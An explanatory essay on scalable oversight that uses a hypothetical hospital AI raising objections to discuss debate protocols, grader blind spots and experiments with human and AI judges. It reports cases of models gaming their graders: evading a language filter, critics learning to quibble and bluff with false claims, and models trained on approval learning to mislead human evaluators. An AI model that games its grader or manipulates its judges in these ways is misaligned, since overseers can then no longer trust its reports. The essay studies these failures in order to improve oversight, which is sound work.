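For random errors, theory predicts that the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

$$J=h-f$$

which is how much more often the grader approves valid answers than invalid ones. For the careless planner, $J=0.8-0.2=0.6$. For the planner with a blind spot, it is $0.6-0=0.6$. The two planners therefore have the same accuracy and the same $J$, but on warnings about staff the second planner's $J$ is 0, because this planner rejects them whether or not they are valid. No average over all objections would reveal that.

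Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such patterns in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models to add and subtract decimals. In one experiment, the grader rejected every correct answer in English. At first the models earned almost no reward. One then learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. After learning to avoid the rule, both got better at arithmetic.

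The hospital's worker could do something similar if the planner objects only to how a warning sounds. A planner who dismisses "nurses will keep private paper lists" might approve a measurement of how much faster nurses find an allergy on paper than in the new system. The worker would then learn to lead with the measurement, which would improve its objections without anyone first having to teach the planner about nurses.

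If the planner rejects the claim in any form, rewording won't help. Egashira and colleagues point out that when a grader rejects everything from one domain, training gives the model no useful signal there, so it can't improve. The usual training methods compare several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average, so if every answer scores zero, none is reinforced. The hospital's worker is in a worse position because it can also say nothing. If training penalizes rejected objections but not silence, as in the model of when a worker speaks, the worker will steadily learn to stay silent about staff.

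Weak-to-strong generalization could still help through a reward model. The hospital could train a model to predict the planners' scores and use its predictions as the worker's reward. If the planners' mistakes were mostly random, the reward model might be more accurate than the planners, and the worker could be rewarded for a valid objection that a tired planner would have rejected. But students recovered only about 10% of the gap on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues also left out the reinforcement learning step, and they list as an open question whether a reward model trained this way would remain reliable when another model learns from it.

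A worker trained by reinforcement learning might not learn to object better than its graders can judge, because it changes the data the reward model sees. A supervised student usually faces test questions much like the ones it trained on, but the worker keeps producing new objections and repeats whichever kinds score well. Over time, the reward model has to judge objections that look less and less like the ones the planners scored. This sort of change made Jeon and colleagues' students fall behind their supervisors.

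Kenton and colleagues trained a mathematics model on a smaller judge's approval, which is a rare direct test of reinforcement learning. If we take the judge's own accuracy as the baseline, the model at its peak closed about 56% of the gap to the version that had the answer key, though the gain didn't last. The comparison is rough, because a judge's skill at solving problems isn't the same as the accuracy of its votes.

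## Does debate help a weaker judge reward the right objection?

If a worker rarely learns to object better than its grader can judge, the hospital could try to improve the grader's verdicts by having a second AI system argue against the worker. In this setup, called *debate*, a *judge* decides which system wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Both systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

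### A debate about Friday

Suppose the planner asks whether the pharmacy's dosage check will still work if the hospital switches off the old database on Friday. The worker argues that it won't, and a second system, the defender, argues that it will. The worker points to Tuesday night's log, which shows the check reading from the old database. The defender replies that technicians moved the pharmacy to the new system on Wednesday morning, so the log is out of date. The worker answers that the technicians changed only the screens that pharmacists use during the day, and that the overnight check runs on a separate machine with its own settings file. The defender claims that this file names the new system too.

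They now disagree about one line in one file. The planner opens the file, finds the name of the old database, and decides in the worker's favor without having to learn how the pharmacy's software works.

If the planner had stopped after the defender's first reply, Friday would have looked safe. Irving and colleagues therefore want a debate to continue until one side thinks it can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels certain earlier.

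The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. A complete case would cover every system that might still use the old database. In the debate, each side attacks only the claim it considers weakest, and a side that abandons its line of argument loses.

That works for a narrow question, but the planner's real decision is broader. If the planner had asked whether to keep the Friday date, the defender could have pointed out that the old system's licence expires that night. The planner would then have to weigh an expired licence against a failed dosage check, which takes more than finding a false statement. Irving and colleagues suggest that one side could summarize all the considerations and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They aren't sure this gives the right result when the considerations can't simply be added together.

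### What perfect debaters could settle

A judge who checks one side's evidence can settle problems in NP, such as whether a schedule satisfies every clause. An opponent extends the judge's reach. Let $H=1$ if the judge rules for the first side on question $q$ after hearing its statements $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and the replies $y_1, y_2, \ldots$. The first side can force a win if

$$\exists x_1\,\forall y_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall y_2\cdots\; H(q,x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\ldots)=1$$

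The debater can choose an opening statement, and then an answer to each reply, so that the judge eventually rules in its favour whatever the opponent says.

Irving and colleagues use a standard theorem to show that such debates can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A polynomial amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The judge needs only polynomial time, so the judge does not have to do the long computation.

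In the scheduling puzzle with 40 departments, suppose the defender claims that exactly 5,310 of the 1.1 trillion possible schedules satisfy all 200 clauses. The planner can't count them, and no single schedule would prove the number wrong. In a debate, the defender also has to say how many of the 5,310 have the pharmacy moving on Friday and how many on Monday. If the total is false, either the two numbers don't add up to it or at least one of them is false too. The worker picks a false one, the defender splits it by the next department, and they repeat this until only one schedule is left after 40 rounds. The planner then checks that schedule against the 200 clauses. Irving and colleagues describe a similar procedure for counting prime numbers.

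The theorem assumes that both sides argue perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. In each round of the example, the worker has to know which count is false, and nobody knows a fast way to find out. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach it.

The only experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. A small judge model identified 59.4% of digits correctly when shown six random pixels. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to argue for different digits. It reached only 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. A planner might therefore ask both sides to commit to a specific claim before they present evidence.

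### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can exploit the fact that its opponent has to locate the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the researcher Beth Barnes, in which the debate is about the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the product isn't prime, so both debaters know that it has factors. The dishonest one claims that it is prime anyway, divides all the smaller numbers into, say, 20 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these 20 claims is false, but to find out which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which is practically impossible. If it guesses, it will probably pick a true claim, and the judge will rule for the wrong side.

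This is an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. If only one of 20 claims is false in each round and the honest debater guesses which one is false for three rounds, it will reach the flaw about once in 8,000 debates. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments also appeared unplanned in earlier experiments that Barnes reported.

A similar problem can arise with large plans. Suppose the defender claims that all 400 tasks in the hospital's plan have the staff, permissions and equipment they need. The worker knows from accounts of similar moves that about four tasks in a plan this size will be missing something, but it can't tell which four without phoning every department. If it has to attack one task, the planner will probably find that task in order and rule for the defender. Finding a flaw would take weeks of phone calls, not a mathematical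 breakthrough, but the debate would end long before the calls were finished.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the side arguing for the correct answer has the advantage even with limited computing time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this requires the debaters to write out the entire argument in a form that people could check, so the hospital's defender would have to document all 400 tasks.

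### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, in which the honest side can express doubt about an argument without finding the false step. The prover divides its claim into parts, and the estimator states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until the judge can check one. In the final round, the prover's reward is

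$$r=s\,(v-\hat p)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the estimate, and $v$ is 1 if the judge finds the part true and 0 if not. The value of $s$ is $+1$ if the prover called the estimate too low, $-1$ if too high, and 0 if the prover accepted it. The estimator receives $-r$.

In the hospital, the defender could act as the prover and the worker as the estimator. The worker gives each of the 400 tasks a 99% chance of having everything it needs. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all of them do is $0.99^{400}$, or about 2%, so the worker doubts the defender's overall claim without saying that any particular task is missing something. If the defender says one of the 99% estimates is too low, it gains 0.01 when the planner finds that the task has everything it needs and loses 0.99 when something is missing. If 99% is about right, the gains and losses cancel out on average. The defender can gain on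 average only if it knows which tasks the worker has misjudged.

The earlier rounds stop the worker from doubting everything, because the defender can earn rewards by finding inconsistencies between the worker's estimates. For example, a worker that gave the whole claim a 2% chance but each task a 99.99% chance would be inconsistent, since the task estimates imply about a 96% chance for the whole claim.

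Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can correctly answer every part of its argument and the argument is *stable*. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low without needing vastly more computing power, even if the argument is unstable. But the bound on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra part in a round, so the hospital would have to split the 400 tasks into small groups over several rounds.

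An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing, and a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. Suppose each part has a 1% chance of being wrong. An argument with 21 steps that all have to be right could fail up to 21% of the time, so $\rho$ is 21. An argument that relies on the majority of 21 agreeing reports would fail at most 1.9% of the time, because at least 11 reports would have to be wrong together.

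A prover with only an unstable argument can lose even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as an error on the side of safety, which makes sense when the prover is defending an AI system's answer. But if the worker raising an objection is the prover, the planner might reject a valid warning that takes 21 delicate steps to explain, and the flawed plan would go ahead. Making the defender the prover avoids that mistake but risks false alarms, because the claim that all 400 tasks are in order is very unstable.

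The guarantees also apply only on average over many questions, so a planner can't use them to confirm that a particular verdict is right. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly. The paper leaves experiments with language models to future work.

### People and models as judges

Experiments with simpler forms of debate have had mixed results. Debate helped judges when only the debaters could read the text, although earlier short debates had not helped people who couldn't read the full text. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, Kenton and other researchers found in 2024 that debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judges answer directly.

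In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 human judgments. They asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with the wrong general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had not trained to debate, then argued for one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other participants took part in a *consultancy*, in which they could question a single AI system that argued unopposed for one of the statements, sometimes the false one.

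| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who saw a debate improved by a statistically significant amount, and people who saw a consultancy did not improve. But the debate group started with lower accuracy, and its final accuracy was modest. The debate group's percentages are consistent with 92 people, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects wrong beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

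Even a reliable improvement of this size would give a worker only a weak signal to learn from. If half of all objections are valid, the signal strength $J=h-f$ of a judge with accuracy $A$ is $2A-1$. A judge with 57.6% accuracy has a $J$ of 0.15, compared with 0.6 for a planner who is right 80% of the time.

Group votes that gave more weight to people who were more confident after the debate had a higher accuracy of 65.3%, which gives a $J$ of 0.31. Carro and colleagues calculated this by regrouping answers they had already collected, so it needs a separate test. Talking in small groups after a debate didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A hospital with several planners might therefore do best to have them score an objection separately and combine the scores.

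Judges' confidence was also somewhat informative about whether they were right. In the pooled results from people who judged debates, 61.3% of answers were correct overall, compared with 74.0% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

The results for AI judges matter because planners' time is limited. Irving and colleagues suggested training models to predict human verdicts so that people wouldn't have to judge every debate. But in Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate made GPT-5.2 a better judge and the much smaller Gemma model a much worse one. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Many of the models probably knew the relevant facts already.

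Using several copies of the same model didn't solve the problem. In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy. Panels that mixed models did better, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in those panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone.

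### When one critique is enough

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a form of debate closer to the hospital's situation. One AI system proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic said whether it agreed and explained why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic didn't have to oppose an answer it thought was right, and the judge could see the whole problem. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic.

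The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers. Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference for the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims.

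In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judges checked less themselves when a critic took part. For gpt-oss-20B, one of these judges, the share of correct verdicts that involved its own checking fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with debate. It often summarized the critic's disagreement as if it were evidence. A planner who reads the worker's objection without opening the log would be making the same mistake.

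The three successful pairings are also relevant to the premise that graders' competence limits what they can recognize. Without the critic's help, these judges had done worse than the critic, but with it they ended up within about three percentage points of the critic's macro-F1. Most of them improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. Across the three pairings, they accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than with consultancy, and rejected roughly the same share of correct ones. In the hospital, graders would recognize more of the plan's flaws without raising many more false alarms.

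Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. But in the debate about Friday, the planner needed the worker's second statement, because the defender's reply mentioned work on the pharmacy's machines that the planner hadn't seen. Elasky and colleagues' judges could see all the material, which may be why later replies added so little.

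The evidence for when debate succeeds comes from only five pairings, and the size of the benefit depended on the instructions. For one pairing, giving the judge simpler instructions cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 percentage points.

### Letting the two sides agree

Debaters who must defend fixed positions can't concede when the other side is right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had two AI consultants look for the exact point on which they disagreed, and let each keep its own answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker model then gave the final answer. The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions where the consultants initially disagreed and exactly one was right.

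| Procedure | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Independent explanations from both consultants | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |

The collaborative method did much better than debate. Picking one of the two consultants at random would have been right half the time, so debate gave these judges almost nothing beyond the two candidate answers. Always following the stronger consultant in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the collaborative method.

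In the collaborative method, the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues report, the judge accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. The judge had no protection when both consultants settled on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. The researchers assume that the consultants are generally honest. When they tried stronger judges with one of the two pairs of consultants, debate did slightly better than the collaborative method.

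If the hospital used this method, the worker and the defender might agree to drop a valid warning before the planner saw any evidence. The planner's approval would then mostly reflect the two systems' agreement. It would be safer for the systems to show the planner their original point of disagreement and the evidence that led one of them to change its position.

### From known answers to plans

These results suggest that one good critique may be enough for objections that a planner can check. Before relying on one critique, the hospital could look for Elasky and colleagues' two conditions. It could compare how well the worker and its planners separate sound old subgoals from those since found to be flawed. It could also record how often planners open the evidence before scoring. A defender would be most useful when an objection depends on facts that the planner can't easily see.

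That advice goes beyond the evidence, because these experiments used questions with known answers. The judges had to pick the true statement, tell whether a program or a puzzle solution was correct, or answer an exam question. Elasky and colleagues hope to eventually help with long-term planning, among other areas, but they tested only code and logic.

Plans also raise a problem that Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018. When events depend on chance, a debater can describe a future in which every step is plausible but the whole is very unlikely. Suppose the worker warns that on Friday the only pharmacist will be ill, the replacement will miss the message, the phone line will fail and the backup printer will jam. If these events are independent and each has a one-in-ten chance, all four will happen on about one weekend in 10,000. A planner who checks the steps one by one might accept each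 as a reasonable worry. The defender could respond with an equally detailed story in which everything goes smoothly, but a dishonest defender could do the same against a realistic warning. Irving and colleagues left open how a debate should handle such cases.

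## What does a critic learn when it is paid to convince?

A grader's blind spots lead it to reject some good objections and approve some bad ones, and training can make the second problem worse. Suppose the hospital's planner approves nine kinds of invalid objection 15% of the time and a tenth kind, requests for pointless backups, 65% of the time. If a worker starts out raising all ten kinds equally often, the planner approves 20% of its invalid objections. The worker will be rewarded most often for the tenth kind, so training will shift it that way. If it ends up raising no other invalid objections, the planner's false-approval rate rises to 65%, although the planner still grades each kind as before. If half of all objections are valid and the planner approves 80% of those, the share of correct verdicts falls from 80% to 57.5%.

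Approval grading could therefore make objections worse than the planner's own judgment, with the worker mostly raising points the planner would dismiss after another hour's thought. Carro and colleagues' experiment couldn't show this because they hadn't trained their debaters to win. Kenton and colleagues did train theirs to win in a Google DeepMind study.

### A solver with an opponent

When Kenton and colleagues trained a mathematics model on a smaller judge's approval alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. In their main experiment, they added a critic. The model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles under different instructions, first writing a solution and then, as the critic, writing a short critique of it. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both before casting its eight votes. If $r$ is the share of votes for the solution, then

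$$\text{solver's reward}=r \qquad\qquad \text{critic's reward}=1-r$$

The judge never changed during training, and neither reward depended on the correct answers.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The researchers express the gain as a performance gap recovered, using the model trained without a critic as the baseline:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx 45\%$$

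This percentage depends heavily on the baseline. If we measure from the judge's own accuracy instead, adding the critic raised the share recovered from 56% to about 76%. The 77.3% also comes from a single training run. If the true figure were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the 45% would rise to about two thirds.

A gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers less and less well. Its assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, while the solver relied on authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. For a hospital that can't tell when to stop training, that stability is probably worth more than the two points.

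Two simpler remedies failed. In a preliminary test, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one. When the solver had to write its solution as short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell faster. This is mild evidence against the idea that planners should favour arguments made of many small steps. But the experiment imposed a format on the solver and didn't change what the judge rewarded.

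### The critic that nobody keeps

In their blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues say they would discard the critic after training and use only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may make false claims, as long as the solver ends up giving correct answers.

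The hospital, by contrast, has people write the plan and needs objections from the worker. What the critic learned is therefore more relevant to the hospital than how well the solver did.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and to criticize only flaws that would change the answer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. The reward formula explains the change. If the critic confirms a correct solution and seven of the eight votes favour it, the critic's reward is 0.125. If it instead quibbles about the wording of the problem and turns one more vote against the solution, its reward is 0.25. Training therefore reinforces the quibble, even though the judge's overall verdict is still right.

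The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had actually skipped, and the judge found those critiques convincing. It also learned to quibble about ambiguous wording, which rarely won a majority of votes but sometimes earned part of the reward. Critics told to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way as those told to be honest.

A planner who scores objections from 0 to 1 could create the same incentive by being polite. If a pointless request for a backup gets 0.3 and saying nothing gets 0, training will favour making the request unless low scores carry a penalty.

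In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, including false claims about what the solution said, and the judge was easily swayed. Almost all of the critic's valid points pointed out copying errors. When the solver could reply to the critique, the judge again focused more on the mathematics. The solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply, though it also learned to reply in more aggressive language. A hurried planner may resemble the weakened judge. If so, it would be worth hearing from a defender before scoring.

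The researchers also instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but it gradually stopped following the instruction because correct answers earned more reward. They instructed the critic to steer the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict, and training didn't correct this. Unlike the solver, the critic had no opponent in that version, so it could make false claims with little penalty.

### A limit on length

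In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, which did not apply to the critic's hidden reasoning. They think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

A subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit would work against some of the objections that the planner already finds hardest to recognize. The hospital's worker could report the pharmacy's overnight query in 30 words. But to show that the new system rounds children's weights dangerously, the worker would need to compare test cases and explain how a small difference in weight changes a dose.

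The hospital could limit the argument but let the worker attach as many logs and test results as it liked. But the worker might then learn that planners give in when given more pages than they can read. A planner could guard against this by opening a few attachments at random and giving a score of zero if any fails to support the claim.

### Knowing a flaw and getting it recognized

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main experiment. To find out whether the model could do better, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and tried two rewards for training the critic alone, this time with the correct answers.

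| | Classifying | Convincing |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's job | Say whether the solution is right or wrong | Persuade the judge of the correct verdict |
| What earns the reward | The critic's assessment is correct | The judge's verdict is correct |
| Result | Learned to classify solutions accurately | Improved only slowly |

Training gave the convincing critic no incentive to quibble, because it rewarded the critic for defending correct solutions and attacking wrong ones, but progress was still slow.

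The comparison separates detecting that a solution is wrong from getting a weaker judge to recognize it. The classifying version showed that the model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but little of that ability carried over to the judge's verdicts. Saunders and colleagues had measured a similar gap between detecting flaws and explaining them to people. Here the gap was hard to close even when training rewarded the critic for closing it.

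A stubborn judge could produce this result without any fault in the critic's explanations. Suppose the judge adopts the critic's assessment with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise keeps its own. If the critic is right with probability $c$ and the judge alone with probability $a$, the share of correct verdicts is

$$(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,c$$

If $a=0.7$ and $\lambda=0.1$, a critic that improves from 60% to 90% accuracy raises the share of correct verdicts only from 0.69 to 0.72. With the classifying reward, the same improvement would raise the critic's score from 0.60 to 0.90, so training on the judge's verdicts would reward it only a tenth as much.

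A difference of 0.03 is hard to learn from because the votes are noisy. If eight independent votes are about evenly split, their average varies from critique to critique with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Training would need roughly 280 critiques at each quality level before the difference stood out clearly from chance.

Kenton and colleagues suggest both explanations but test neither. The model might also have recognized wrong solutions by their general appearance without knowing where the error was, which would leave it with little to tell the judge. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and the researchers didn't analyse the critiques from this experiment in detail.

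A hospital would respond differently to each cause. Averaging several planners' scores would reduce noise, and a demonstration on a test copy of the system might persuade a stubborn planner. If the worker can't find the flaw, the hospital needs a better worker or a longer search.

The judge's task may also have been harder than a planner's. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer, so even after accepting a critique, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. A planner can approve a warning about the pharmacy after confirming that the dependency exists and matters, without working out a complete new plan.

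*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) had two small language models judge about 3,300 claims each. The models usually rejected legitimate updates that contradicted what they believed, even when they were given the trusted source and told it was correct. If planners behave the same way, a log entry won't always convince someone who is sure the pharmacy has already moved.

Judges can also give in too easily. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges inspected the same database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false assessment from a supposed expert, and it wrongly failed the migration with a score of 0.70, while the other scored it 0.99. This is a single example, but it suggests that a worker could earn such a judge's approval by sounding like an authority, whatever the evidence showed.

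### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies AI debate, found in 2026 that having a critic helped but that optimizing it added almost nothing. The group used selection to imitate training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and weaker models scored the results. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each side took several random draws from its pool and kept whichever did best with the judge. With ten draws, the critic ends up with the most damaging of its 50 critiques about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw.

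On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the scores but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique removed that effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made essentially no difference to accuracy on programming problems, formal proofs or visual puzzles. The study selected only 28 questions for its main results, and Arcadia Alignment doesn't think it settles whether optimizing the critic is useful.

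Kenton and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from their preliminary runs. When they paired the solver with a critic that didn't train alongside it, the results were no better than with the judge alone. A difference in method could explain the disagreement. Training can create a habit that works across many questions, but selection can't, because it chooses the best critique for each question separately.

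Training may even favour such habits. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the results suggested that skill at convincing the judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. The hospital's worker might learn which tone wins approval during the database move and use it again when reviewing a ward closure, where its knowledge of pharmacy software is of little use.

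The critics in Arcadia Alignment's study also had no hidden reasoning, so the judge often saw them name several supposed flaws and take them back before they found a real one. By then the judge was suspicious. The hospital's worker should therefore finish investigating before it writes to the planner, because false starts can make the planner less likely to approve a valid objection.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss another team's concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack sound solutions with harsh and unfounded criticism, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In the hospital, the equivalent mistake would be a planner approving an invalid objection. Someone who looked only at the solver's accuracy would miss this failure.

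*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to persuade them. Researchers gave each debater one of two possible answers to defend, so a debater making a misleading case for the wrong answer faced an opponent defending the correct one. In contrast, the critics that learned to bluff the weakened judge had no opponent who could reply.

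### When people do the grading

An earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), seemed to show that training on human approval teaches models to mislead people. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that stood in for human approval. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

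Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the experiment, but barely changed how many outputs were correct. In one reading experiment, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. If the hospital's false-approval rate rose by that much while the recognition rate stayed at 0.8, the signal strength $J=h-f$ would fall from 0.39 to 0.15. The worker would then learn much less from training about which objections were valid.

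The programming experiment suggests how this can happen without anyone intending it. The people judging the programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. To imitate this in training, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed elsewhere, and its code became harder to read. A planner who always checks the same two things, such as dates and budgets, could teach a worker to get those right and be careless about everything else.

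However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, for instance, training often gave the model too little of the story to answer the question. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, accuracy rose along with the reward, but they didn't repeat the tests with people. The original study still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. It may apply more to a planner who grades objections without seeing the relevant logs.

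Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University tested human judges, without training any models, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They showed each of 369 participants one AI debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a human bias, using devices such as jargon, extra length and faulty logic, without changing the facts of the story.

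The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four kinds of rhetoric seemed to help, by 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none of these individual effects was statistically significant. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. A model that trained against people for months might find something more effective.

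The shift favoured the manipulated side whether or not it was right. If planners responded in the same way, better rhetoric would raise the recognition rate and the false-approval rate by similar amounts. An increase of 8.6 points would raise an invalid objection's chance of approval from 45% to about 54%. If the penalty for a rejection equals the reward for an approval, the worker would then gain on average by raising the objection, even though it has found nothing new.

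Only 30% of participants could say which side had used the manipulative style. Of those who could, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing rhetoric might therefore help a planner resist it, though the people who noticed may already have been more careful readers.

People also judged more accurately when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but each story had a fixed order and that side spoke first in two of the four, so those two mysteries may have been easier.

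Liu and colleagues told the debaters which kinds of rhetoric to use, so their experiment shows that people are susceptible to rhetoric, but not that training would teach a critic to exploit this. Kenton and colleagues showed critics learning such habits, but from an AI judge. CriticGPT, which reported bugs that didn't exist, comes closer to showing a critic learning them from people, though most of its human raters had the advantage of knowing about a planted bug.

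Among the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on something else, such as a suspect's motive. The study didn't test whether directing people to physical evidence would make them more accurate. A hospital could try this with its planners by requiring them to open the log or test result behind an objection before they enter a score.

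## Can graders be made better without paying the AI for long-run results?

If planners have to open the log before they enter a score, they know more when they grade, and the worker still gets its reward at the same time as before. Other ways of improving graders are more ambitious, and some make the grade depend on results again. Myopic training allows a grader to learn from almost anything, as long as an action's grade doesn't depend on what that action later caused. Whether a method meets this condition depends on where it gets its information about real flaws and whether the worker could have influenced that information.

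### Strengthening the overseer and the agent together

Paul Christiano proposes compensating for a weak overseer by having each agent help oversee the next. In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, an essay preserved on Arbital, he argues that a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one. The new agent can then oversee one slightly smarter still, and so on until technology, rather than the overseer, limits how smart the agents can get.

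Let $R_n$ be the kinds of valid objection that the overseer in round $n$ recognizes. A worker trained on that overseer's approval can learn to raise everything in $R_n$. In the next round, this worker helps the planner grade. The process makes progress as long as

$$R_0\subset R_1\subset R_2\subset\cdots$$

and it stalls at the first round in which the extra help doesn't let the planner recognize anything new.

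The planner at first accepts warnings about seven of the ten flaws in the hospital's plan. Suppose the worker trained on those scores gets good at finding places where two systems disagree. When its successor warns that the new system rounds children's weights differently, the first worker runs 500 test patients through both systems and lists the 12 children whose doses change. With that list, the planner accepts the warning in 20 minutes instead of needing a pharmacist and a day of test data, so training can reward warnings like it. The planner may never accept the warning about nurses' paper lists, however many rounds there are, because no assistant can show the planner something that hasn't happened yet.

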